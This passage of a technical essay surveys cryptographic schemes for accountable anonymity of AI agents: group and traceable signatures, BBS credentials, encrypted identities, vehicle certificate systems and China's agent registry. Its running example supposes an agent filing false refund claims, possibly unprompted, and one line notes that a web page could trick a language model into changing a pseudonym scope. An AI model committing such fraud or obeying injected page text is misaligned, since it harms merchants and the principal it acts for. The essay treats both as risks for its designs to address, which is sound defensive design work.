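In the version just described, the issuer creates (A, x) and gives it to Alice's agent, so the issuer knows the agent's entire private key. A dishonest employee of the issuer could use that key to sign forty false refund claims. The signatures would be valid, they would open to Alice, and nothing in them would distinguish them from her agent's own. Full traceability does not help, because it assumes the issuer is honest.

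To prevent this, Boneh and colleagues sketch an interactive join in which the agent contributes a secret of its own. The agent picks a number y and could, for example, send the issuer only h₁ʸ, from which nobody can feasibly recover y, along with a proof that it knows y. The issuer picks x as before and computes the A that satisfies

Aᶻ⁺ˣ · h₁ʸ = g₁,

where h₁ is another public value. The agent's key is now the triple (A, x, y), and each signature has to include a proof that the signer knows all three. The issuer knows A and x but not y, so it cannot sign as Alice's agent.

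The issuer could still invent a member with a y of its own and enter that member in the registration table under Alice's name. The personal key pair in the 2005 model helps here. If Alice uses it to sign the value A when her agent joins, an opener who accuses her can be required to produce that signature, which the issuer cannot forge.

No join protocol protects Alice if an intruder copies her agent's keys after the agent has joined the group. Opening the intruder's signatures will identify Alice as the signer, and she will need other evidence to clear her name.

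### Who manages the group

In the simplest arrangement a single *group manager* acts as both issuer and opener. For Alice's agent, the manager might be the AI company that runs it, a shopping platform that both shops use, or a public body. The choice affects how much a signature is worth to the services and what an opening reveals:

| Group manager | What a service learns from a valid signature | What opening one refund claim reveals |
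|---|---|---|
| AI company | One of the company's customers is behind the request | Alice's account, with whatever name and payment details the company collected |
| Shopping platform | One of the platform's registered users is behind the request | Her account, probably with a delivery address and past orders |
| Public body | Someone whose identity the state has checked is behind the request | Her legal name |

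An AI company would be the easiest manager to set up, because it already has accounts for its users. But a company that runs the agent on its own servers may see all four tasks anyway, in which case the group signature hides Alice only from the services. The company might also be reluctant to open a claim, because Alice is its customer and because it could become a defendant if the agent made up the false claims unprompted. The account details may also be weak evidence in court if nobody checked them.

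A shopping platform has more reason to pursue refund fraud. It also sees the records of both shops and can open any signature in them, so Alice would be anonymous to the individual sellers but not to the platform. The clinic and the employer would probably not accept signatures from the platform's group, so her agent would need to join another group to deal with them.

With a public body as manager, the anonymity set is largest, and opening a signature reveals the name most useful for a lawsuit. But one authority could then open the signatures from a clinic visit and a job application as easily as the one from a refund claim. Whoever the manager is, opening one signature reveals nothing about the others, but nothing in the mathematics prevents the manager from opening more of them. Only rules or a division of the opening key could prevent that.

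A group signature proves only membership. It does not stop the clinic and the employer from matching their records by Alice's name, or assure the clinic that the agent acts for this particular patient. It also gives a service no way to address the agent later, such as to send a refund. Quispe and colleagues solve that last problem with a scheme in which anyone can create a fresh "nickname" for a member, which only that member and the opener can connect to the member's other nicknames. The member can then prove that the nickname is theirs and sign under it. The researchers built a prototype for exchanging digital tokens on the Ethereum blockchain, in which each transfer can go to a new nickname.

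### Finding all of one suspect's signatures

The refund shop also cannot see that forty claims come from one agent. Suppose it received 500 claims that week, 40 of them from Alice's agent, and it can prove that one of those 40 is false because the item never left the warehouse. Opening that claim reveals Alice's name but not which other 39 claims came from her agent. With an ordinary group signature, the opener would have to open the remaining 499 claims to find them, and would learn who was behind 460 claims that have nothing to do with her.

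Kiayias, Tsiounis and Yung proposed a remedy in *Traceable Signatures* (2004). They acknowledge that it may sound paradoxical to protect privacy by adding another way to lift it. Their scheme keeps the usual opening of single signatures and adds two steps, *reveal* and *trace*. In *reveal*, the group manager uses the record of Alice's join to compute a *tracing trapdoor*, a secret specific to her. In *trace*, anyone with the trapdoor can test whether a signature is hers. If it is not, they learn nothing more about who signed it. The trapdoor does not let them sign in her name.

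In a simplified version of such a test, each member has a secret number t, and each signature includes a fresh random value R together with Rᵗ. Someone who knows Alice's t can raise R to that power and check whether the result matches the second value. To anyone else, the pairs in two of her signatures look unrelated. The zero-knowledge proof in the signature has to show that the agent used its own t, since otherwise the agent could make one up to avoid tracing.

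For the refund claims, the manager would open the one provably false claim, compute Alice's trapdoor and give it to the shop. The shop could then test the other 499 claims itself. If several shops had lost money, each could search its own records at the same time, without sending all its customers' signatures to a central office.

The work of testing grows in proportion to the number of signatures, which could be a burden when agents produce millions of them. Libert and Yung, in *Efficient Traceable Signatures in the Standard Model*, discuss an alternative by the cryptographer Sherman Chow in which the tracer recomputes a set of tags from the trapdoor and the shops look for matches. This is faster, but its proof of anonymity only covers an attacker who sees a fixed number of signatures from each honest member, and a busy agent might well exceed that number.

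The main drawback of tracing is that Alice's trapdoor works on everything her agent signs with the same key, including future signatures, and not just on refund claims. Someone with the trapdoor who obtained the clinic's records could find her visit in them, and could find her job application in the same way. One proven false claim would thus be enough to rebuild the profile that separate identities for each task were supposed to prevent. Kiayias and colleagues intend this, since they want investigators to be able to trace all of a suspect's transactions. Such tracing may be justified for a serious crime, but hardly for a $30 refund. Alice's agent could limit the damage by joining separate groups for shopping and health care, but each group would be smaller and she would have to register more than once.

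Kiayias and colleagues add that the manager could ban a member by publishing the trapdoor. Every service would then recognise Alice's agent and refuse it, which restores the ban that He and colleagues give up. But any service with old records could also search them for her signatures.

Boneh and colleagues describe a different kind of revocation, in which the manager publishes the banned member's private key. Anyone can use it to compute a new public key for the group, and every member except the banned one can update their own key to match. All agents have to keep up with these changes, and anyone could use the published key to sign at services that are slow to update. *Group Signatures with Verifier-Local Revocation* (Boneh and Shacham, 2004) sends revocation messages only to verifiers, so the other members do not have to do anything.

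Traceable signatures also let a member *claim* a signature. If the gift arrives broken, Alice's agent can prove that it placed the order without exposing anything else it has signed. In an ordinary group signature scheme, it could do so only if it had stored the random numbers from every signature it made. Libert and Yung strengthened the definition to prevent dishonest members from copying someone else's claim or claiming signatures they did not make. Their signatures take up to 2.6 kilobytes, or 3 with a stronger form of anonymity. That is more than ten times the size of the 2004 signatures, partly because Libert and Yung prove security without Boneh and colleagues' assumption that the hash function is perfectly random.

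### Security chips without an opener

Many ordinary computers support a close relative of group signatures. A security chip can report which software a computer is running, so that a bank, for example, can check that nobody has tampered with the software. To keep sites from tracking a computer by these reports, Boneh and colleagues suggested that the chips use group signatures, where the group is all computers with such a chip.

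The industry's specification for the chips includes *direct anonymous attestation*, which also hides each chip among all the genuine ones but has no opener. If someone extracts a key from a chip and publishes it, verifiers can put that key on a list and reject its signatures. A site can also ask for a pseudonym that stays the same on every visit to that site but differs elsewhere, so the site can notice when one chip makes far too many requests.

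The bank doesn't need an opener because it only wants to know whether the chip is genuine. If the check fails, it refuses the connection and loses nothing. The refund shop has already paid by the time it discovers the fraud, so it will want either a name or a way to limit the number of claims before it pays.

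## Anonymous credentials that carry an encrypted identity

Some of Alice's services need facts that a group signature cannot prove. The clinic must know that the agent acts for one of its patients, and the gift shop must know that the buyer is an adult if the gift is a bottle of wine. An *anonymous credential* can prove such facts without becoming a stable identifier. The issuer signs a list of facts about the holder, called attributes. The holder then proves the ones a service asks for, using a new proof each time that nobody can link to earlier ones.

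David Chaum proposed anonymous credentials in 1985, six years before group signatures. In his system, each organisation would know a person by a different pseudonym, and even colluding organisations could not track anyone (Orrù, *Revisiting Keyed-Verification Anonymous Credentials*, 2024). In 2001 Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published the approach that became standard, in which the issuer signs a commitment to the attributes and the holder later proves in zero knowledge that it knows a signature on them. Chairattana-Apirom et al. (2025) credit them with the first practical scheme, although Orrù also calls an earlier one by Stefan Brands practical.

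The 2001 design, He and colleagues point out, already included an optional manager, or opener, who could recover a user's identity. Users had to trust this manager to do so only when required, and Camenisch and Lysyanskaya noted that several parties could share the role.

### One signature on several facts

Many current proposals use a signature called BBS, after Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, whose 2004 group signature contained the first version. *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, Kalos and colleagues, 2025) specifies a modern form that Stefano Tessaro and Chenzhi Zhu shortened in 2023.

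Suppose a public body issues a credential to Alice's agent with four attributes, each written as a number: a secret k that only the agent knows, Alice's name n, her health insurance number p, and her date of birth d. As in the group signature, the issuer has a secret z and has published w = g₂ᶻ. There is also one fixed public value for each attribute, h₁ to h₄. The issuer combines everything into

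B = g₁ · h₁ᵏ · h₂ⁿ · h₃ᵖ · h₄ᵈ,

picks a random x, and computes A, which is B raised to the power 1/(z + x). The pair (A, x) is the signature. Anyone who knows the attributes can check it with the equation

e(A, w · g₂ˣ) = e(B, g₂).

With no attributes, B reduces to g₁ and the pair is exactly a member's key in the 2004 scheme. The signature stays the same length however many attributes it covers. The issuer can sign k without seeing it, just as it can admit a group member without learning the member's secret y.

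### One presentation, step by step

When the agent books the clinic visit, it wants to reveal n and p and to hide k, d and the signature itself.

1. The agent picks two fresh random numbers, a and b, and disguises the signature by computing A′ = Aᵃᵇ, D = Bᵇ and B′ = Dᵃ / (A′)ˣ. It sends the clinic these three values along with n and p.
2. The clinic checks that e(A′, w) = e(B′, g₂), which is true only if B′ equals A′ raised to the issuer's secret z. An honest agent passes because Aᶻ⁺ˣ = B, so Aᶻ = B / Aˣ, and raising both sides to the power ab gives (A′)ᶻ = B′.
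3. The agent proves in zero knowledge that it knows the a and x that turn D and A′ into B′. It also proves that it knows b, k and d such that D is g₁ · h₁ᵏ · h₂ⁿ · h₃ᵖ · h₄ᵈ raised to the power b. The clinic fills in n and p itself, so the proof fails if the agent lied about either.
4. As in the group signature, the agent computes the challenge with a hash function. It includes the clinic's name, the time and a random number from the clinic, so that nobody can reuse the proof elsewhere.

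The disguise is perfect in a strict sense, because for any other credential with the same n and p, some choice of a and b would have produced the same three values. Even the issuer cannot recognise the signature it made, whatever records it kept. Looker and colleagues note that a large quantum computer could forge credentials but could not break this privacy.

The agent can prove a fact about an attribute without revealing the whole attribute. To buy the wine, it can prove that the birth date d is more than 18 years ago without revealing the date.

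A presentation normally reveals who issued the credential, because the verifier needs the issuer's public key. Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis (2026), in *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet*, point out that this can reveal a person's citizenship or university. For an agent, it could reveal which small AI company Alice uses, shrinking her anonymity set to that company's customers. Their remedy for BBS is for the agent to prove that its issuer is on a list the verifier trusts. With 64 issuers on the list, the proof takes less than 5 kilobytes. For much longer lists, they offer a constant-size proof, but it relies on another trusted party to certify the issuers' keys.

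### Batches of single-use credentials

The European identity wallet, which every EU member state must offer by the end of 2026, instead uses batches of ordinary single-use credentials, each with its own device key. The issuer signs a hash of each attribute combined with a random number. The holder can then reveal only some attributes by disclosing each one along with its random number.

An issuer and a service can still trace the user by pooling their records. Lehmann (2026), in *EUDI Wallet & Anonymous Credentials*, says that batches of credentials cannot prevent this, and argues that the EUDI wallet therefore falls short of the unlinkability that EU law requires.

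Burmeister, Fennig and colleagues (2026) show in *Invisible Traces* that a dishonest issuer can deviate from the issuing procedure so that any service with a short tracing key can identify users, and the users cannot detect the deviation. This is easier than storing every signature and repeatedly comparing records with services, which could be dismissed as too laborious or too obvious to happen. They also suggest lightweight countermeasures, but these stop only the hidden version of the attack, so an issuer that keeps full records can still compare them with services.

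Batches are also a poor fit for agents. Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat (2025), in *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials*, list several practical problems. The issuer's signing work grows with the batch, a wallet that runs out while offline stops working, and any credential used twice links the two uses. An agent that identifies itself 3,000 times a day would need 3,000 signatures a day from its issuer, and would have a constant incentive to reuse credentials.

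Europe chose batches mainly because of rules and hardware. Regulated uses of the wallet must rely on approved cryptography, which does not yet include zero-knowledge proofs. A credential must also be tied to a key inside a secure chip, to stop people from copying it, and the chips in today's phones can only make a common type of ordinary signature called ECDSA. Flamini and colleagues give rough estimates of what an anonymous credential would cost with different combinations of signatures:

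| Issuer signs with | Device signs with | Time per presentation | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBS | A signature suited to zero-knowledge proofs | 10 ms | 1 KB |
| BBS | ECDSA | 350 ms | 1.5 to 125 KB, depending on the type of proof |
| ECDSA | ECDSA | 400 ms | 300 KB |

The method in the last row needs no change by issuers or phone makers, but its proofs are very complex. An agent making 3,000 presentations a day would need 20 minutes of computing and 900 megabytes of traffic, compared with 30 seconds and 3 megabytes for the method in the first row. An agent on a server does not depend on a phone's chip, so its designers may be able to use the first method sooner than wallet designers can. Standards are another obstacle, because in June 2026 BBS was still a draft at the IRTF, the research counterpart of the IETF.

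### Pseudonyms from a scope

None of this helps the refund shop to recognise a repeat offender. For that, the agent can use the secret k in its credential to compute the kind of per-service pseudonym that Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest:

nym = H(scope)ᵏ.

H is a hash function that maps any text to an element of the same number system as the credential. For a given k, the same scope always gives the same pseudonym. Under a standard assumption, pseudonyms from different scopes look unrelated to anyone who doesn't know k.

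The agent also has to prove that it used the k the issuer signed, or it could make up a new k for each claim. With Schnorr's proof, the agent gives a single answer for k, and the shop uses it in two equations, one for the credential and one for the pseudonym. If the two values of k differed, at least one equation would fail. The security chips described earlier produce their per-site pseudonyms in the same way.

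The value k must stay secret, because anyone who learns it can recompute all of Alice's pseudonyms, including past ones. An issuer that chose k for every member could therefore trace them all. Kalos and Bernstein (2025), in *BBS per Verifier Linkability*, mention a use for this ability, where a central authority tracks purchases of a controlled substance but individual shops cannot. In the procedure the paper specifies, however, the agent and issuer each contribute a random number, and only the agent knows their sum, which is k.

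Mayrhofer and colleagues warn that a quantum computer could retroactively link recorded pseudonyms, although the rest of the proof would reveal nothing. Constructions without this weakness are less efficient but still practical.

The shop relies on the issuer giving each person only one credential, with one secret k, as much as it relies on the mathematics. A principal with three different secrets has three pseudonyms in every scope. If Alice runs ten agents and each has its own k, she can still use the shop after nine bans, but if they all share one, a thief who breaks into any of them can trace all ten. Mayrhofer and colleagues already consider it hard to copy k safely between a person's phones, and agents may be harder to keep track of than phones.

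### Who chooses the scope

Suppose Alice's agent files its forty claims over five days, eight a day. What the refund shop can see depends on the scope:

| Scope | What the shop sees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's name | One pseudonym with forty claims | Ban it for as long as the credential lasts |
| The shop's name and the date | Five pseudonyms with eight claims each | Ban it until midnight |
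| A new number for each task | Forty pseudonyms with one claim each | Nothing, because the claims look unrelated |

The first scope also links every honest purchase Alice makes at that shop, for years if the credential lasts that long. The third scope, a per-task identity, protects her best. It is still useful to a service because the agent can return under the same pseudonym to ask where the order is or report a broken bottle.

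If the agent chooses the scope, it can pick a new one for each claim, so the pseudonym doesn't limit how many claims it makes. Letting services choose the scope allows them to link their records. The clinic and the employer could both ask for a pseudonym in the scope "shared-2026", and Alice's agent would give them the same string. Both already know her name, but the gift shop could ask for the same scope and learn her name by comparing records with them.

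Mayrhofer and colleagues therefore want the wallet to take the service's name from the certificate that secures the connection, so that no service can obtain pseudonyms made for another. This fixes the site in the scope, but not the date or the task number. A reasonable rule would let the agent choose the task number when the pseudonym only serves to continue a conversation, and fix the scope in advance when the pseudonym is meant to limit abuse. For instance, the shop could publish that the scope for refund claims consists of its name, the word "refunds" and the current week. The agent would refuse anything broader. Its ordinary program code has to enforce this, because a web page could trick a language model into using a different scope.

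A published weekly scope also helps with the problem that led Kiayias and colleagues to traceable signatures. If Alice's 40 claims among the shop's 500 all came in the same week, they share a pseudonym, so the shop can already link them. It needs a name for only one of them and never gets a trapdoor that would also work on the clinic's records.

### Encrypting the name to an opener

To get that one name, the shop needs an opener, and batches of single-use credentials create one unintentionally, because the issuer's records can be matched against the shop's. *Overview of Privacy and Unlinkability* (2025), by researchers working on a more private alternative to the Swiss electronic identity system, which also uses batches, describes a proposal to deal with people who lend out their credentials by matching the government's records against a service's. The researchers object that users would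 lose their anonymity and their trust, and that laws could later change to allow wider access to the records.

*Verifiable encryption* turns the opener into a deliberate part of the design. The opener has a secret v and publishes V = gᵛ. The agent picks a random number r and sends the shop

C₁ = gʳ, C₂ = Vʳ · gⁿ.

As in the group signature, a fresh mask hides the value, which here is Alice's name n. The opener removes the mask by computing C₂ / C₁ᵛ = gⁿ and finds the matching entry in a register of names.

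The agent proves that it knows r and n, and that this n is the one in its credential, to show that it has not encrypted nonsense or somebody else's name. As with k, it does this by giving a single answer that has to satisfy two equations. The shop then knows that the ciphertext contains the name the issuer signed, but it still has to trust the issuer to have signed the right one.

The hash that produces the challenge should include the text of the refund claim, because otherwise the shop could attach the ciphertext from an honest purchase to a false claim. The opener should also check the whole proof before decrypting anything, because an altered ciphertext would fail this check.

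Verifiable encryption is already available outside research. In *Exposing bad actors behind anonymity with traceable credentials*, Dock describes its own product, in which holders encrypt chosen attributes for regulators. In *JWP-BBS*, Bormann (2026) proposes a credential format that provides fresh commitments to chosen attributes, and a designer can attach further proofs to those commitments. An encrypted identity could be attached this way, and services that did not need it could leave it out.

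### The cryptographic forensic trail

Mishra, Chevalley and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed recent proposal of this kind in *Frontdoors, Not Backdoors*. They worry that today's anonymous credentials let people sell anonymous proofs of age online without being caught. They argue that governments will see this as a security problem and settle for systems with weaker privacy, such as batches. They propose that the wallet produce a *cryptographic forensic trail*, a randomised encryption of the user's identity, with every presentation. Most of the team works at the Swiss university EPFL, and one member works at armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement office.

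Three kinds of institution share control over opening. The police investigate, a judge decides whether they have good enough grounds, and one or more digital privacy organisations watch over both. Mishra and Burkhart (2026), in *Towards Accountability for Anonymous Credentials*, an earlier version of the same work, set out the procedure:

1. The wallet attaches a trail to each presentation.
2. When somebody discovers misuse, the police gather evidence until they have probable cause.
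3. The police ask the judge for a search warrant.
4. If the judge grants it, the police, the judge and the privacy organisations run a joint computation that decrypts the relevant trails and no others.

The privacy organisations are there mainly in case the police and the judge collude. According to Mishra and colleagues, the organisation can then detect the misuse and block further use of the system. This is a substantial safeguard, since in many countries the same government pays both the police and the courts. However, it does not guarantee that abuse will never start, and a person whose clinic visits have already been exposed gains little from a later block.

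Decrypting an identity requires the police, a judge and a privacy organisation to take part, so no two of them could do it alone. Nothing in the design would stop all three from colluding. The privacy organisation could also obstruct a legitimate investigation by refusing to take part, so its independence matters to victims as well as to users. How to divide a decryption key, and whom to trust with the parts, is a large question. *Overview of Privacy and Unlinkability* suggests consumer protection agencies as one of the key holders, but warns that the result is still a potential surveillance tool.

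In February Mishra and Burkhart argued that the trail could run on phones, and by August the team had a prototype. They built it on two types of elliptic curve, the number systems behind most modern signatures. Existing secure hardware supports one type, and the other suits zero-knowledge proofs. The trail increased the computation needed on the user's side to present a credential by 13 to 16%, and they conclude that deploying it in smartphone wallets is feasible.

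That overhead is small, and it agrees with results from a neighbouring field. In *Efficient Transaction Traceability for Auditable Privacy-Preserving Ledgers*, Androulaki, De Caro and colleagues (2026) added tracing to a system based on anonymous credentials, which took a few extra milliseconds per transaction. However, the same encryption would be a much larger percentage of a 10-millisecond BBS presentation than of a 400-millisecond ECDSA proof. The figure also leaves out the work of the services and the three institutions. The institutions' work is likely to be the slowest part, because it involves a judge.

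### From a person's wallet to an agent

Mishra and colleagues designed the trail for people who carry a wallet on their phone, but an agent usually runs on a company's server. Software needs k, n and the signature to make a presentation. If they are on the server, the company can read Alice's name and recompute her pseudonyms at every service without asking any judge. Alice could keep the credential on her phone and let the agent request presentations from it, but the phone would then have to be online whenever the agent worked and approve most requests without asking her.

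A secure chip in a data centre could stop a thief from copying the credential. *Device-Bound Anonymous Credentials With(out) Trusted Hardware* (Friedrichs, Harding and colleagues, 2025) presents the first protocol that ties an anonymous credential to such a remote chip while preserving privacy. The protocol does not protect the attributes that the agent's own software has to handle.

An agent could also show an identity wallet thousands of times a day, while a person might do so a few times a week, and every trail puts an encrypted copy of Alice's name in some service's files. A quantum computer could break elliptic-curve encryption without help from the three institutions, so whoever collects trails now may be able to read them later. It would be safer to require a trail only for actions that could justify a warrant, such as a refund claim, and not for comparing prices.

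The procedure also assumes that a crime has occurred. Selling proofs of age is plausibly a matter for the police, but many disputes about agents will concern a wrong ticket or a broken contract, where there is no probable cause for a search warrant. Even the forty false claims, at $30 each, total only $1,200, so a busy police force might not take the case. A version for agents would need to let a civil court start an opening on the victim's behalf.

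Finally, the trail contains the identity of the credential's holder, so it would lead to Alice but not to the copy of her agent that filed the claims, unless the designers added an instance number as another attribute and encrypted that too. An agent that works for a company would need a different issuer, because national identity wallets start from a person's identity card.

### Compared with a group signature

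A group signature is closely related to a credential with an encrypted identity. In the 2004 scheme, the three T values are already a verifiable encryption of A. A credential separates proof from encryption, so designers can decide for each service what the agent proves, what it encrypts, and who can decrypt it.

| | Group signature | Credential with encrypted identity |
|---|---|---|
| What a service learns | That the signer is a member | Any attributes the agent proves |
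| Can a service recognise a returning agent? | No | Yes, within an agreed scope |
| Who can open | The group's opener | The opener to whom the agent encrypted |
| Can a dishonest issuer frame Alice? | Not in the 2005 model | Yes, unless the designers prevent it |

The choice of opener, the party that can decrypt the identity, may be the most valuable addition. The clinic already knows Alice's name, so it could do without an encrypted identity. The refund shop could require one that only a consumer tribunal can open. No single authority could then open everything Alice's agent does, whereas the manager of a large group can. But a shop with market power might insist on an opener that it controls, so agents would need a list of acceptable openers, just as they need rules for scopes.

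Preventing framing takes more care than in a group signature. A dishonest issuer could give itself a second credential with Alice's name and its own k, and every presentation of that credential would open to her name. The remedy from the 2005 model still works if Alice signs gᵏ when she enrols and the agent later encrypts gᵏ instead of her name. An accuser then has to produce her signature on the decrypted value, and the issuer can't use her real gᵏ because it doesn't know her k.

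The extra functions take up little space. In Orrù's version of BBS for issuers that check presentations themselves, as a shopping platform might, a presentation with one hidden attribute takes 256 bytes and one with five takes 384. On the same curves, the pseudonym described above would add 48 bytes and the encrypted name 128. The added complexity is a bigger drawback, since a mistake in any of the linked proofs could let an agent encrypt somebody else's name. Every service that asks for an encrypted identity also has to store it for as long as a dispute might arise, and its value to a thief depends on how well other institutions guard the decryption key, which the service never sees.

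## Revocable pseudonyms and records split between institutions

Alice's agent can use ordinary, short-lived certificates that show only a pseudonym, while two or more organisations each keep part of the record linking that pseudonym to her. Services do not have to store her name, even in encrypted form. An investigator tracing a false claim has to get every part of the record. This approach needs no zero-knowledge proofs, so it can use signatures that today's hardware supports. Its weakness is that the organisations can trace anyone by combining their records, even without a good reason.

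Engineers have worked out a detailed version for cars, and a Chinese system applies a simpler one to AI agents.

### Certificates for connected cars

Cars that warn each other of hazards broadcast their speed and position up to ten times a second. They sign these messages so other cars can ignore fakes, but a car that always used the same key would leave a record of its owner's movements. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes a US system that gives each car many certificates to switch between. Observers can still sometimes follow a car by the positions it reports.

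In an early field test, each certificate was valid for five minutes. A car would need 105,120 of these a year, and one that rarely connects to the system might have to store more than 300,000. Over 95% would go unused, because the average American commutes for less than an hour a day. Brecht and colleagues instead recommend at least 20 certificates that are all valid for the same week, or about 1,040 a year, with enough in storage for one to three years. An observer can link two uses of the same certificate, but only within that week.

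At full size the system would issue about 300 billion certificates a year to 300 million vehicles. An authority that signed them all and knew who received them could track every car in the country, so the design divides the work:

1. The car sends a *registration authority* a single request, which contains a public value A = gᵃ and a recipe for expanding it. A proxy hides the car's location.
2. The registration authority checks that the car is entitled to certificates. It expands the request into many public keys of the form A · gᶠ, with a different number f for each certificate, and shuffles them with other cars' requests. The prototype shuffles 10,000 requests at a time, or a day's worth if that comes first.
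3. A *certificate authority* multiplies each key by another random value gᶜ, signs the result, gᵃ⁺ᶠ⁺ᶜ, and encrypts the certificate so that only the car can read it.
4. The registration authority passes the encrypted certificates back. Only the car knows a, so only the car can compute the private key a + f + c.

| Body | What it knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Registration authority | Which car asked for certificates | What the certificates look like |
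| Certificate authority | What every certificate looks like | Which car received it, or which certificates belong together |
| Each of two linkage authorities | Half of a hidden mark in each certificate | The other half |

In the car system, a service that colluded with the certificate authority would still not know which car it had dealt with unless the registration authority also helped. The European wallet has no such split, because a single issuer signs each batch of credentials.

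### Cancelling future certificates but not past ones

To ban a car with a three-year supply, the system might have to list more than 3,000 certificates. The linkage authorities make a much shorter entry possible. For each car, each of them picks a random secret seed, s₁(0) or s₂(0), and computes a new seed every week by hashing the last one:

s₁(i) = H(s₁(i − 1)), s₂(i) = H(s₂(i − 1)).

For certificate number j in week i, each linkage authority scrambles j, using its seed for that week as the key. Leaving out some details, the certificate authority combines the two results into a *linkage value* and writes it in the certificate:

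v(i, j) = E(s₁(i), j) ⊕ E(s₂(i), j).

The symbol ⊕ means combining two strings bit by bit, so that neither half reveals the result.

Suppose a car sends false warnings in week 30. The system publishes s₁(30) and s₂(30). Every other car can use these seeds to compute the 20 linkage values for that week, and can hash the seeds to get the values for week 31 and each later week. It then rejects any certificate that carries one of these values. Nobody can work out the seeds for week 29, because that would mean reversing the hash, so the car's earlier journeys stay unlinked. Each entry takes about 40 bytes, so a list of 10,000 banned cars takes about 400 kilobytes.

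This would only partly help Alice, because the published seeds cover the whole current week, including the days before the ban. Her agent did all four of its tasks in one week, so if the refund shop had it banned on Friday, the seeds would also match the certificates it had shown to the clinic and the employer since Monday. Changing the seeds daily would limit the exposure to one day.

The linkage authorities also keep each car's first seed, from which they can compute all the later ones, so together they could link the car's past certificates too. Brecht and colleagues require separate organisations to run the two linkage authorities, and also to run the certificate authority and the registration authority, because either pair could link a car's certificates. The certificate authority and one linkage authority could also do this together. The system is safe against one dishonest organisation,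 but not against two that share their records.

In *Privacy-Preserving Certificate Linkage/Revocation in VANETs Without Linkage Authorities*, Simplicio, Cominetti and colleagues (2018) describe two attacks on the revocation process that exploit chance matches among large numbers of values, and show how to prevent them. They also show how to remove the linkage authorities, which would make the system cheaper and give attackers fewer targets.

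### Comparing two certificates without a name

The linkage authorities can also help with an investigation before anyone is banned. A *misbehaviour authority* collects reports of suspicious messages. To check whether two messages came from the same car, it gets the encrypted halves of their linkage values from the certificate authority and shows them to one linkage authority, which can answer with just a yes or no.

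This would suit the refund shop. If the shop could prove one of its 500 claims false, an investigator could compare that claim with the other 499 and find the 39 that came from the same agent. The investigator would learn nothing about the remaining 460 except that they did not come from that agent, and nobody would receive a trapdoor that also worked on the clinic's records. But an investigator allowed unlimited comparisons could link everyone's certificates. Brecht and colleagues strongly recommend that the authorities limit the number of requests, demand a signed authorisation for each, and keep logs for regular audits. In 2018 they considered how much the linkage authorities should reveal, and when, to be an open question.

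These steps don't reveal a name. When the system bans a car, the registration authority blocks its enrolment certificate, the long-term credential it uses to request new certificates, without showing that credential to the misbehaviour authority. This is enough to stop a faulty transmitter, but the refund shop wants its money back, so a version for agents would also need a record tying each enrolment to a person. *SECMACE* (2017) describes an alternative design for vehicles that keeps a record linking each short-lived pseudonym to the vehicle's long-term identity for this kind of accountability.

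When Brecht and colleagues wrote, the US system was moving from research to a proof of concept. An early version had been tested in a field trial, and the Department of Transportation planned to use the newer one in its connected-vehicle pilot programme. The industry association 5GAA still includes a linkage authority among the roles in *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025).

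### How well the pattern fits agents

Much of the car system's complexity exists because cars may not connect for months, whereas agents are online whenever they work. Brecht and colleagues note that if devices could request new certificates frequently, the system could refuse to renew a banned device's certificates instead of using revocation lists. An agent with one-hour certificates would lose access within an hour of a ban, and nobody would have to publish seeds that link its tasks.

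But frequent requests create a different privacy problem. *Towards Deploying a Scalable & Robust Vehicular Identity and Credential Management Infrastructure* (2016) criticises the US design because the registration authority, which knows a vehicle's identity, also forwards its requests, and so knows when they arrive and which authority handles them. That can be enough to guess which pseudonyms belong to the vehicle. If Alice's agent asked for a certificate at 10:02 and the clinic saw a new one at 10:03, the registration authority and the clinic could match the two by time. Shuffling hides this only if the agent can wait for thousands of other requests. Fetching a day's supply of certificates every morning would be safer.

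A large supply of certificates makes it easier for one agent to pose as many. With 20 certificates valid at once, Alice's agent could appear to the refund shop as 20 customers, and a limit of three claims per customer would let through 60 false claims. *SECMACE* prevents this for vehicles without relying on trusted hardware. One way to prevent it is to issue certificates whose validity periods never overlap, but an agent running several tasks at once would then have to use the same pseudonym for all of them.

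Brecht and colleagues also assume that each car keeps its keys in secure hardware, which an agent on an ordinary server may not have. The part of their design most worth copying is probably the division between a body that knows who requested a credential and a body that signs it without knowing who requested it. This division would remove the main privacy flaw of batch credentials and needs no new kind of signature.

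### China's agent-identity layer

The system that He and colleagues built splits the record between two government agencies, an arrangement they call "split-knowledge binding". The Ministry of Public Security runs the national service people use to prove their identity online. The State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under the national planning agency, keeps the register of agents through a joint venture. A third body, the internet registry CNNIC, assigns agents their addresses. Outsiders cannot test the system, so the builders' description is the only detailed evidence of how it works.

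For Alice, the process would go as follows:

1. **Identity check.** Alice opens SIC's app, which sends her to the ministry's app. The ministry checks her face and gives SIC a confirmation and a *pairwise reference*, a number that stands for Alice at SIC and nowhere else. SIC knows that she is a real person but not which one, and it issues her a personal identifier.
2. **Agent key.** Alice installs SIC's connector software where her agent runs. The agent creates a key pair and keeps the private key. SIC issues a credential that ties the public key to her personal identifier, and CNNIC gives the agent an address that looks like an email address. For another agent, she repeats only this step.
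3. **Proof at each call.** When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it generates a fresh proof from the credential. The proof shows that a verified principal stands behind the agent, but hides her personal identifier. The service keeps a record of it.
4. **Trace.** If the refund shop takes its record to the authorities, a legal authority can order SIC to hand over the pairwise reference for that agent. It then separately orders the ministry to look up the reference.

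| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The reference and Alice's legal identity | Anything about her agents |
| SIC | The reference, her personal identifier, and her agents' keys and addresses | Her name |
| CNNIC | Each agent's address, public key and current location online | Any link to a person |
| Service | A record of which agent called, and when | Her name, the reference and her personal identifier |
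| Legal authority | Both halves, once it has compelled both agencies | |

If the principal is a company, the national register of organisations takes the ministry's place. Binding an agent is voluntary under current law, but the pressure to do so will grow as more services require it.

The split has an advantage over an encrypted identity, because services hold no copy of Alice's name that a quantum computer could decrypt later. A thief who broke into one of the two agencies would get either names or agents, but could not tell which agent belonged to whom. The design also assumes that Alice's agent runs on her own computer, phone or cloud account rather than on an AI company's servers, so no AI company sits between her and her credential.

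### What the two agencies can still see and do

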